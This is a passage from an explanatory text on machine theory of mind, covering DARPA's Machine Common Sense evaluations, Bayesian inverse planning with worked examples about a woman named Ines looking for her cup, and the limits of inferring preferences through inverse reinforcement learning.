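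Every system was more likely to call a plausible scene implausible than to make the opposite mistake, a bias Moore and colleagues found in all of their evaluations of object understanding up to then. This matters for interpreting a surprise signal, because a machine that calls every scene implausible will catch every violation and, on a test with equal numbers of plausible and implausible scenes, get half the answers right without understanding anything. The evaluators allowed for this by including scenes in which hardly anything happens and measuring how often each system called those plausible.

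The restricted training may have contributed to the bias. A system trained only on plausible scenes with certain shapes might treat any new shape as a violation, detecting novelty rather than impossibility. Researchers who study infants have to rule out the same explanation. Whatever the cause, such a system would be of little use in a kitchen. If it registers surprise both when Ines goes to the cupboard and when she goes to the dishwasher, we can't tell what it expected her to do.

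A surprise signal also doesn't show whether a machine can use what it apparently knows. The evaluators therefore planned interactive tests, in which the machine moves around a simulated room to reach a reward. In the test of object permanence, it watches the reward disappear behind one of two identical screens and then has to go to the correct side. Both kinds of test are necessary because looking and reaching can give different results in young children. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through a solid obstacle, but two-year-olds trying to get a falling object ignore the obstacle and reach for where the object would have landed without it. Moore and colleagues wanted to see whether machines that borrow principles from child development would show the same mismatch.

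### What is known about the agent tests

The 2022 paper also contains the evaluators' list of concepts about agents, which is shorter than Gunning's:

- Agents have preferences among the objects they might pursue.
- Agents act efficiently.
- Agents associate with others who behave helpfully.
- People prefer agents who act helpfully, and judge this by what those agents intended and believed, given what they had observed.
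- Agents share a set of common characteristics.
- Agents know only what they have seen or experienced.
- Agents can solve problems for others and pass on knowledge.

The fourth concept involves belief, and it resembles Woo's experiment, in which toddlers preferred an agent who opened the wrong box for a good reason. Ines's case depends first on the concept that agents know only what they have seen.

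Other members of the evaluation team tested the first four concepts, and one group of them published the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The PIAGET group took the remaining three. By 2022 it had finished eight watching tests and expected the programme to produce about forty tests of all kinds by its end. The work continued, because CACI's *Machine Common Sense Documentation* (February 2024) includes example scenes with agents and interactive scenes.

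The 2022 paper reports results only for objects, and no final scores for the agent tests appear to be public. DARPA required a written report on every six-monthly evaluation, so the scores presumably exist, but DARPA's page about the programme describes its aims and gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether any system reached the fourth-year targets for agents, or came close.

Moore has since given a talk, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, which he billed as a post-mortem of the programme. The abstract mentions weaknesses in current AI that the programme brought to light, but it doesn't name them or give any scores. He also discussed the evaluation on a podcast, Human Centered's *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* (2025). Its summary describes tools built on large language models as increasingly "intelligent" but lacking a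 baby's ability to generalise to new situations without words or further training. Moore ran many of the tests, so his view deserves some weight, but the summary includes no measurements to support the claim, and AI models have improved a great deal since April 2025.

DARPA did publicise its robot work, describing three experiments in a June 2022 press release (DARPA, 2022). A four-legged robot from the University of California, Berkeley, adapted its walk to changing ground, including slippery steps covered in leaves, without using a camera. Cassie, a two-legged robot at Oregon State, learned to carry shifting loads such as sloshing liquid. It also walked on a treadmill for several minutes. Before this training, it had fallen immediately. A robot hand from the University of Utah picked up unfamiliar objects with more than 93% success, compared with 78% for existing methods. All three systems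 had trained entirely in simulation. Shrobe called the experiments important milestones.

These are good results in robotics, but none of the three robots had to work out what anybody wanted, saw or believed. The release introduced them by restating the aim of modelling how children understand objects, agents and places, so readers could easily think the programme had made similar progress in all three areas. Shrobe was more careful that week, telling C4ISRNET that it was "tricky to really measure how much the systems understand" and that a raw performance score might not be enough.

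The programme's public results on reasoning about agents come from individual teams, not from DARPA's own evaluation. They include a Bayesian model that the programme funded, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, and AGENT, a set of animated tests that IBM Research's *IBM, MIT and Harvard release "Common Sense AI" dataset at ICML 2021* (2021) presented as part of IBM's work for DARPA. The evaluators released all of PIAGET for anyone to use, so its tests may well outlast the systems first evaluated on them.

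Robotics researchers still borrow from infant experiments, mostly to test reasoning about objects. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), which has no category for agents, tests whether robots can find things behind clutter, under covers and inside drawers, and whether they can recover an object after watching it being hidden in one of several places.

### How language models changed the web-reading half

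The web-reading teams had a clearer target, which was to score 80% on five sets of questions from the Allen Institute. Oren Etzioni, who ran the institute, called common sense the dark matter of AI in MIT Technology Review's *The US military wants to teach AI some basic common sense* (2018), saying it was hard to describe but visible in its effects on everything.

The first set contained multiple-choice questions about everyday events, which the institute had derived from captions and descriptions of videos and films. The second used images for questions about similar events. The third was about finding the most likely explanation for some observations, and the fourth covered everyday objects and what people do with them. The fifth was about social behaviour and how everyday events affect people. One such question might be what Ines will probably do next after finding her cupboard empty.

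To prevent cheating, the institute had teams submit their finished programs to be run on hidden questions, gave them only a final score, and limited their attempts. This kept the questions secret, but language models such as Google's BERT had learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text, some of which probably contained the facts the questions were about. A model could then choose the right answer from an association it had learned, without following the chain of reasoning the question's author intended.

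DARPA had imagined that teams would build a repository of common-sense knowledge that a question-answering system could consult, and some did. *Machine Common Sense (MCS) Multi-modal Open World Grounded Learning and Inference (MOWGLI)*, from TWC, a group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, describes one project's knowledge graph, a network of facts built around an existing database called ConceptNet and linked to others such as Wikidata. But TWC also reports that systems using language models had come close to human performance on many common-sense tests. High scores on those tests no longer distinguished a system that could reason from one that had only been trained on a lot of text, so TWC began working on new ways to create tests.

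Others tried to establish what the existing tests measured. *Exploring and Analyzing Machine Commonsense Benchmarks* (2020) presents a scheme for sorting questions by features such as the type of knowledge involved (social knowledge or knowledge of events, for example) and the type of reasoning required. Researchers can use such a scheme to check whether a system with a good average score does badly on social questions. The hypercubes did roughly the same for the childlike systems.

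People had typed in the facts for Cyc and Open Mind Common Sense, but by 2022, according to DARPA, the web-reading teams were also building a "machine-authored" knowledge base, which they expected to be larger, more varied and of higher quality. They had also begun to use video. One method learned from large collections of videos to forecast what people would do up to thirty seconds ahead, which is closer to watching Ines in her kitchen than anything in the robot experiments. DARPA gave no accuracy figure for this method, and a system can learn to make such forecasts without representing what the person believes.

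## How can beliefs and desires be computed from what a person does?

*Inverse planning* means inferring an agent's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would make the observed actions sensible. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this to vision. Computer graphics turns a description of a scene into an image, and vision recovers the scene from the image. Similarly, planning turns a goal into a series of actions, and an observer who sees only the actions has to infer the goal. The observer therefore needs a model of how the agent plans and a way to reason backwards from the actions.

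### Planning for a known goal

Suppose Ines is standing in a hallway, with the kitchen five steps to her left and her bedroom five steps to her right. To plan a route for her, a program needs a list of the *states* the world could be in (here, her possible positions), the *actions* available in each state (a step left or right), and a rule for how each action changes the state. It also needs numbers for the *cost* of each action, such as the time or effort it takes, and the *reward* of each outcome, which is how much that outcome is worth to her. Computer scientists call a problem described this way a Markov decision process.

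Suppose each step has a cost of 1 until she reaches her goal. If the goal is the kitchen, stepping left leads to a total cost of 5. Stepping right leads to a total cost of 7, because after that step she is six steps from the kitchen. Q(s,a) is the usual symbol for the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When there are only costs to count, Q is the negative of the total cost, so it is −5 for left and −7 for right. A program can compute these values by starting at the goal, where the remaining cost is zero, and working outwards one position at a time.

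A perfectly efficient agent would always choose the action with the highest Q. An observer that assumed this would soon be in trouble, since one pointless step would rule out a goal for good, however well the rest of the path fitted it. The usual remedy is to assume that the agent chooses better actions more often, but not always:

π(a|s) ∝ exp(βQ(s,a))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to one. The *efficiency parameter* β measures how reliably the agent picks the best action for its goal. An agent with a β of 0 ignores its goal and picks at random. As β grows, differences in cost affect the choice more, and an agent with an infinite β always picks the best action. In the hallway the two actions differ by two units, so Ines steps towards the kitchen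 with probability 73% if β is 0.5, 88% if it is 1, and 98% if it is 2. The value of β depends on the unit of cost. If we measured her walk in half-steps, every cost would double, and half the β would describe the same behaviour.

### From the steps to the goal

Now suppose the observer doesn't know where Ines is going. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal after seeing what she did:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) P(goal)

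The last term is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before she moved. The middle term is the *likelihood*, the probability that she would have acted as she did if she had that goal, and it comes directly from the planner. The result is the *posterior*.

Suppose the observer starts with even odds between the kitchen and the bedroom, and β is 1. Ines takes one step to the left. She would do this with probability 0.88 if she wanted the kitchen and 0.12 if she wanted the bedroom, so the posterior for the kitchen is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12), or 88%. Each step to the left multiplies the odds in favor of the kitchen by about 7.4, so after two steps the kitchen is at 98%. The observer can also predict her next step by averaging what she would do under each goal, weighted by that goal's current probability. After two steps to the left, it expects a third with probability 87%.

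The prior matters most when the observer has seen few actions. If the observer initially thought the bedroom nine times as likely as the kitchen, one step to the left would raise the kitchen's probability to only 45%, and two steps would raise it to 86%. An uneven prior can also be a reasonable default. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) describes a model that treats goals close to the agent as more likely from the outset.

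If Ines steps left and then right, the two steps cancel out and her goal is as uncertain as before, but the pair of moves is evidence that her β is low. An agent with a β of 1 makes that pair of moves about 11% of the time, whichever room it wants, while an agent that moves at random makes it 25% of the time. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a model that DARPA funded under Machine Common Sense. Over several episodes, the model estimates how efficient each agent is and which objects that agent prefers. It starts by giving a red object and a blue one equal probability. After eight episodes in which the agent clearly went for the blue object, it gives blue a probability of (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%, for the next episode. If the blue object is out of reach, the model removes it from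 the list of possible goals and predicts that the agent will go for the red one.

### Aliens in mazes

People might reach similar conclusions about Ines by a much simpler method. Baker and colleagues tested this in 2009 by showing sixteen people animations of a small circle moving through a maze. The researchers told them the circle was an alien heading for one of three marked places, A, B or C. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. A wall stood in the alien's path, and in some mazes the wall had a gap.

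Participants judged the alien's goal partly by the paths it could have taken but didn't. When the wall had a gap and the alien still went around the end, they thought B was an unlikely goal, because an alien going to B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. When the wall was solid and the alien took the same path, participants thought B about as likely as A.

The researchers correlated the average ratings with the predictions of several models (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). A planning model that gave the alien one fixed goal reached 0.82. It did badly when the alien changed direction, because it could only treat the turn as noise. Allowing the alien to change its goal now and then raised the correlation to 0.97. But a crude rule with no real planning, which assumed the alien wanted whatever it had last moved towards, reached 0.96.

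So a simple rule is usually enough to guess where someone is going. The crude rule failed mainly when the latest steps fitted both A and B and only the earlier path could distinguish them. In one such case, the alien had ignored the gap, so participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the crude rule made the two about equally likely.

Another experiment separated the models more clearly. Twenty-three people watched an alien reach the same place several times and then predicted its route from a new starting point. In some conditions it always passed through one square, even when this took it well off the shortest path, and people concluded that it meant to visit that square. The predictions of a model that allowed for one stop on the way had a correlation of 0.96 with people's predictions. The correlation was 0.54 for the models based on changing goals and on recent movement, which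 treated each detour as a new change of goal and so gave no basis for predicting another like it. For the fixed-goal model, it was −0.03.

No single model agreed best with people in every experiment, so one might suspect that the researchers could always find one that fitted. Their partial answer was that, in each experiment, the model that agreed best with people also best explained all the movements in that experiment, so people may work out from the evidence what kinds of goals an agent has. The best value of β is harder to defend as a fact about the aliens. It ranged from 0.5 to 5 for the best-fitting models, and the researchers suggest that it was lowest in the second experiment partly because the task was harder and partly because they had told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens chose where to go. So β reflected how confident the participants were as well as how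 efficiently the aliens moved.

These results fit both the theory and the simulation accounts of theory of mind. Baker and colleagues proposed separating the two by measuring how the observers themselves plan in a maze and seeing whether their own habits predict how they interpret others.

### Adding what the agent believes

The aliens could see the whole maze, but Ines can't see into the dishwasher, so the planner has to work from what she believes.

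The standard tool is a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be, updates these probabilities when it sees something, and chooses actions that are worthwhile on average given its current beliefs. Such an agent may walk to a window first if looking through it could save a longer trip round the building, even though nobody has given it the goal of gathering information.

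The observer now has to infer a belief and a desire together. In the model from *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), the observer multiplies four probabilities for every combination of belief and desire. The first is the prior probability of the agent's initial beliefs, its desires and the situation. The other three are the probabilities that the agent would see certain things from where it stands, then come to hold a certain belief, and then act as it did given that belief and its desires. Researchers call this approach *Bayesian theory of mind*.

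A simplified version of the cupboard scene shows why the observer can't deal with beliefs and desires separately. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that Ines wants her blue cup and a 0.2 chance that she wants biscuits, which she and Paul always keep in the cupboard. She goes to the cupboard with probability 0.95 if she believes that what she wants is there, and otherwise with probability 0.05. If she missed Paul moving the cup, there is a 0.9 chance that she still believes it is in the cupboard. If she saw him move it, the chance is only 0.02, to allow for forgetting. The numbers are invented, but the calculation is the real one:

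| Why Ines might go to the cupboard | She missed the move | She saw the move |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the cup and believes it is there | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684 | 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.015 |
| Wants the cup and believes it is elsewhere | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.004 | 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.039 |
| Wants biscuits | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.190 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.190 |
| Total | 0.878 | 0.244 |

Dividing each entry by its column total gives the posterior. If Ines missed the move, the best explanation for her trip is that she wants the cup and falsely believes it is in the cupboard, with probability 0.684 / 0.878, or 0.78. If she saw the move, the best explanation is that she wants biscuits, with probability 0.190 / 0.244, also 0.78. Her action and the observer's priors about what she wants are the same in both cases, so the explanations differ only because of what she saw.

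The column totals are the observer's predictions before she acts. The probability that she goes to the cupboard is 88% if she missed the move and 24% if she saw it.

An observer that assumes everyone knows the truth also gets Ines's desires wrong. It would assume she knows the cup is in the dishwasher, so wanting the cup would explain her trip badly (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04) and wanting biscuits would explain it well (0.19). It would conclude with 83% confidence that she wants biscuits. A robot that reasoned this way would offer her biscuits while she was looking for her cup.

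### The food-truck experiments

Baker and colleagues tested the full model on stories in which a hungry student leaves his office to visit one of three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese or Mexican. The campus has only two parking spots. In one story, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot from the door, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck until he can see round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this judge that he likes Mexican food best and had probably expected to find that truck in the far spot. An observer that considered only the trucks present as possible goals could not reach this conclusion, because the Mexican truck is not in the scene.

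Sixteen people watched 73 animations of this kind, with different buildings, trucks and routes. After each one they rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out from a student's behaviour which of three food carts stood in each of three places. They knew that the student liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. In one example, he sees the cart to the north, goes to look at the one to the west, and then returns to the north without checking the east. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west. The Afghani cart must have been closed, because he would have stayed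 if it had been open. If he had found the Colombian cart in the west, he would have gone on to look in the east. The model's inferences matched the participants' in this example, and across all the examples they had a correlation of 0.91 with people's judgements. Twelve-month-olds, who seem to infer a hidden obstacle from a jump, may be making a much simpler inference of the same kind.

The researchers compared the model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the student always knew where everything was. Another assumed that walking cost him nothing. The third had no concept of belief or desire, and converted features of his movement, such as whether he was heading towards a truck, directly into ratings. The correlations were as follows:

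| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement features only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing beliefs from the model also made it worse at judging desires, as in the case of Ines and the biscuits. Removing costs left it almost unable to judge beliefs. This makes sense, because if walking were no trouble, a long walk would not be evidence that someone expects to find something.

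The model based on movement did just as well as the full model on beliefs. It had an advantage because the researchers fitted its weights directly to the participants' answers, with ten weights for the first experiment and another 48 for the second. Its predictions also fell mostly into two clumps, so it captured a broad division between cases but few of the differences within each group. Still, reproducing people's belief ratings in the first experiment did not require a theory of mind.

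The correlation of 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks. The 73 animations fall into seven basic types, such as going straight to the near truck, or checking the far spot and coming back. The model distinguished these types very well, but within a type, the small differences it predicted in desires had no detectable relationship to people's ratings, which hardly varied. For beliefs, it had some success with these finer differences.

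The researchers had also left out five animations because the student in them behaved irrationally. This is reasonable in a test of whether people assume rationality, but a kitchen robot also has to interpret what Ines does on mornings when she is half asleep.

### Weighing costs against rewards

So far the observer has known what every action costs and had only to infer what the agent wants and believes. Real people differ in what they find tiring as well as in what they like. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The naïve utility calculus*, propose that even young children take both into account. On their view, people assume that an agent chooses the plan with the greatest *utility*, meaning the rewards it expects minus the costs it expects, and does nothing if every plan would cost more than it is worth. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to infer rewards and costs together:

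P(costs, rewards | actions) ∝ P(actions | costs, rewards) P(costs, rewards)

Some choices are therefore much more revealing than others. If Ines climbs on a chair to get the blue cup when a clean mug is on the counter, she must like the blue cup a good deal better. If both are on the counter and she takes the blue cup, she may like it only slightly better. Refusals are more revealing when the object is easy to get. Turning down a cup within easy reach shows that she hardly wants it, but leaving one on a high shelf could mean that she doesn't want it, can't be bothered to climb, or can't climb.

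In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Counting choices gives a tie. But the choice at equal distances shows that crackers are worth more to the puppet, and the other choice shows that the difference is too small to justify the extra walk:

0 < reward of crackers − reward of cookies < extra cost of reaching the crackers

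The children correctly said that the puppet preferred crackers. Ten-month-olds expect an agent to choose the target for which it jumped a higher barrier, so they may be making an early version of this comparison.

Children can also use what someone likes to infer what is difficult for them. In a related experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and another liked them equally. The crackers were on a high box and the cookies on a low one, and both puppets took the cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried. The other puppet had no reason to make the effort, so its choice wasn't evidence of whether it could climb.

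Children even consider how hard an action is for someone when they judge that person's character. Two-year-olds watched one puppet operate a musical toy at the first attempt and another succeed only after several. Both puppets then refused to help the child's parent with the toy. The toddlers preferred to play with the skilful puppet but judged the clumsy one to be nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it.

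What an agent expects to enjoy depends on its beliefs and may differ from what it does enjoy. Four-year-olds watched two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber. One puppet then tasted its rambutan and said "yuck", and the children concluded that it had never had the fruit before. An observer that treated the choice as proof of a lasting preference would mistakenly bring that puppet another rambutan.

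These experiments support the general idea but don't test the equations closely, because the children only had to choose between two answers. A companion paper with the same main title, *The naïve utility calculus*, reports a stricter test, in which people judged the costs and rewards of agents travelling through more complicated scenes. A model that inferred costs and rewards together matched their judgements better than models that inferred only goals. Researchers have since extended the approach well beyond choices about food. According to *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, inverse planning models can closely match people's inferences about habits and intelligence as well as beliefs and preferences, but predicting subtle social emotions requires more than these models usually include.

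The theory can explain the same action in more than one way. If Paul takes the long way home, he may want something he passes on the way, or he may simply like walking, in which case the walk is itself the reward. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are costly and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations only when this one fails. Every method that starts from behaviour faces the problem of how far behaviour alone can settle such questions.

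They also caution that the calculus describes how people *think* others decide, which may not be how others really decide. Economists have found many situations in which people do not maximise utility. The aliens and students were shapes on a screen with no actual desires, so a correlation of 0.9 shows that a model agrees with human observers. This agreement is useful in a machine that has to get on with people, because the machine will at least make the mistakes they expect, but it does not guarantee that the machine has inferred Ines's beliefs and desires correctly.

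### What the computation costs

Inverse planning takes a lot of computation because each hypothesis requires its own plan. An observer who considers ten possible desires and twenty possible beliefs has 200 combinations to check against each new action, and must work out what a sensible agent would do under each one. A computer can do this easily for a small maze. It gets much harder when the agent has incomplete information, because the planner has to find good actions for every state of belief as well as every position. In the experiment with the carts, there were 24 possible worlds (six arrangements, with each of two carts open or closed), and an agent could divide its belief among them in infinitely many ways. Finding the best plan for such problems is intractable in general, which means the computing time can quickly become impractically long as they grow.

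Researchers therefore use approximations. Baker and colleagues used planners that work out good actions for a limited selection of beliefs, and by 2017 the best such planners could handle problems with millions of states. Baker and colleagues also point out that an observer could infer desires and beliefs in turn instead of considering every combination at once. It could start by assuming that the student has no idea what is in the far spot, infer his desires from his route, and then use those desires to infer what he had believed at the start.

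Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoided much of the computation by calculating path lengths only from places the agent had visited and the places next to them. For each one, their program ran A*, a search method that finds the shortest path and uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance to avoid exploring unpromising directions. They also replaced the continuous range of β with five values between 0.2 and 0.8, which were enough to distinguish purposeful agents from aimless ones.

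An observer can reduce computation further by assuming that the agent doesn't plan very far ahead either. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) presents Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which models an agent that plans a little, acts, and then plans again. The observer keeps a collection of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. When the agent acts, the observer gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the action and less to the others. It extends a plan only when it needs to explain new behaviour.

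This saves time and may also describe people better. The β formula treats every mistake as a separate slip, and *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* acknowledges that it covers only unsystematic errors. Suppose Ines is visiting a strange building and walks five steps down a dead-end corridor. With a β of 1 and two wasted units for each wrong step, an observer using the formula would give this a probability of about one in 40,000. But if she hadn't planned far enough ahead to discover the dead end, all five steps have a single cause and are unsurprising. By allowing for limited planning, the method can infer goals from behaviour that includes backtracking, or even mistakes that make the goal impossible to reach.

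Inverse planning takes even more computation when agents think about each other. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended it to scenes with several agents, such as one trying to climb a hill while another helps or hinders it. The observer has to infer how the second agent's rewards depend on whether the climber succeeds. If the second agent also has to guess what the climber wants, the observer has to model that agent's inverse planning as part of its own. With 100 hypotheses at each level and no shortcuts, two levels require 10,000 plans and three require a million. This problem didn't arise in the food-truck experiments because the student wasn't thinking about anyone else's mind.

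Nested beliefs are also easy to program incorrectly. Chandra and colleagues give the example of Zoe, who wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know which one he will choose. In a general-purpose language for probabilistic models, a programmer can write a description of Zoe that looks reasonable but predicts that she is almost certain to find him. The error is that the program lets her choose her bar using Ali's actual choice, which she can't know. The researchers' own language, memo, tracks which agent knows what and rejects the faulty program with an error message. It also speeds up nested reasoning by running models on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once, though the number of hypotheses still multiplies with every level.

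The observer has to be given some knowledge before it starts, and faster computers don't help with this. The maze model was given the layout of the maze, the effect of every movement and the penalty for each movement, along with the assumption that the circle was an agent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues simplified the physical world by dividing a continuous space into cells and making barriers vanish instantly when they actually faded gradually. For their main results they gave the model exact positions instead of images, though a version that started from three-dimensional scenes performed about as well. They admit that this preparation takes more work as environments become more realistic and goals more complex.

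The list of possible goals causes a subtler problem, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the explanations it is given. Suppose Ines saw Paul move the cup, but she still goes to the cupboard and ignores the biscuits. If someone who wants biscuits would ignore them 5% of the time, and someone who wants the cup would ignore them 95% of the time, the observer will now be 84% sure that she wants the cup. But she knows where the cup is, and she is probably there for a plate. The observer can't infer this because getting a plate isn't on its list of goals.

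*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a way to infer goals without a fixed list. In its example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, and there are too many possible words to plan for each one. The observer instead proposes candidate words based on the blocks it sees, such as "pink" when the letter i is on top of the letter n. It then uses inverse planning to check whether the agent's moves make sense for each candidate, and drops those that don't fit. In a kitchen, an observer who sees an open cupboard full of plates might similarly propose that the person wants a plate.

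Even then, a person has to tell the program what blocks are and how they stack. Chandra and colleagues observe that every probabilistic model of this kind covers a particular agent doing a particular task and has the relevant knowledge built in, such as the rules of noughts and crosses. Unless a machine can write such models itself, a person has to write a new one when the task changes, for example when Ines leaves the kitchen to look for a food truck.

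## Can behaviour alone reveal what a person wants?

Inverse planning starts from an assumption about how an agent turns desires into actions, usually that it picks better actions more often. No amount of watching Ines would reveal what she wants without some such assumption, and an observer whose assumption is false might predict her very well but still be wrong about her desires.

Computer scientists mostly study this problem under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer watches behaviour and infers a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every action in every state. The reward function replaces a short list of possible goals, such as reaching the kitchen or the bedroom.

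### Many rewards for one behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of all reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that one of these functions gives a reward of zero for everything. If nothing matters to Ines, walking to the cupboard is as good as anything else she could do.

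The noisy-choice rule excludes that answer, because an agent with nothing to gain would act at random, but it leaves others. Some differ only in their units, which is harmless because Ines's preferences keep their order. Others are less obvious. Suppose a rug in the hall gives her 3 units of pleasure when she steps onto it and takes 3 away when she steps off. Every route to the kitchen that crosses the rug gains 3 and loses 3, so the rug has no effect on which route is best, and an observer can't tell from her routes whether she likes it. One could attach a number to every place in the flat in the same way, adding it when she arrives and subtracting it when she leaves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the general theorem that even if the observer knows how the world works and how much the agent cares about the future, behaviour determines the reward function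 only up to a set of numbers like these.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that more varied evidence can resolve the ambiguity for agents who follow a noisy-choice rule. An observer can do this by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of concern for the future. The ambiguity may also do little harm if the machine only acts in familiar conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. Those suggestions were for the same kind of journey the travellers were already making.

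### Desires and mistakes

All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

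Their first theorem is very easy to prove. For any behaviour and any reward function at all, some planner connects the two, since a planner may simply ignore the rewards and produce that behaviour regardless. Suppose that Ines always opens the cupboard when she comes home, whether or not Paul has moved her cup. At least four accounts fit perfectly:

| Account of Ines | Her rewards | Her planner | What a helper should then do |
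|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 for getting the blue cup | Looks where she last saw it | Fetch the cup from the dishwasher |
| Fully rational | 1 for opening the cupboard, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest reward | Open the cupboard for her |
| Anti-rational | −1 for opening the cupboard, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest reward | Keep her away from the cupboard |
| No desires | 0 for everything | Opens the cupboard whatever the rewards are | Nothing in particular |

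Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we cannot rule out accounts that seem contrived, such as the last two, by preferring simple ones, as scientists usually do. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Ines's behaviour has a million lines. Every account that fits must be at least about that long, because running its planner on its rewards reproduces the behaviour. But the three odd accounts need only a handful more lines, for instance to specify "give 1 to whatever this program would do, and pick the highest", so they are among the simplest accounts available.

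The ordinary account probably needs more code, because it has to specify how forgetful Ines is, how impatient she is, and how easily an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate or wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part but label it a conjecture. Even if it is false and the ordinary account is the shortest of all, the odd ones are only a few lines longer. An observer could also reverse both halves of the ordinary account, so that Ines hates the cup and always does what she thinks will serve her wishes worst. This takes hardly any extra code, so simplicity can't distinguish a desire from its opposite. All these results assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the ordinary account takes a single character.

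Watching Ines in more places helped with the rug, but it doesn't help here, because an odd planner can also fit whatever she does in those places. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help either. The potential damage is large. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

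The theorem shows that ruling out the anti-rational Ines requires something other than her behaviour, but it doesn't make her any more believable.

### When the model of error is false

In practice, researchers supply a planner, and they may supply the wrong one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer that allows only for random slips can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later. An observer that attributes the missed deadline to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

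A false model may fit the data perfectly. Suppose Ines opens the cupboard first on 70% of days and the dishwasher first on 30%, for whatever reason. If the observer gives the cupboard a reward of −0.36 and the dishwasher −1.20, the noisy-choice rule with a β of 1 reproduces those percentages. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the same is possible for any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. If people don't choose this way, the method still produces a definite reward, but it need not be the agent's own.

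Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a numerical example of how bad the error can be. A person chooses a dial setting from 0 to 1. What the person wants depends on a hidden value θ. Low settings are best if θ is near 0, and high settings are best if it is near 1. The observer sees one choice, a setting of 1, assumes the noisy-choice rule, and infers that θ is about 1. But in this example, people whose θ is below 0.001 give a billion times the usual weight to a tiny sliver of the dial around 1. Hardly anyone else would choose a setting in that sliver, so the choice is overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0, and the observer is as wrong as it could be about what this person wants. If the sliver is a trillionth of the dial wide, this quirk affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, so the observer's assumption about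 how people behave is still almost exactly right.

Hong and colleagues contrived the quirk to cause trouble and don't expect to meet it in life. They also proved a more encouraging result. Suppose that raising the reward of an option never makes a person who already prefers it switch to another, as when chocolate gets better and a chocolate lover goes on choosing chocolate. Under a precise version of this condition,

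expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

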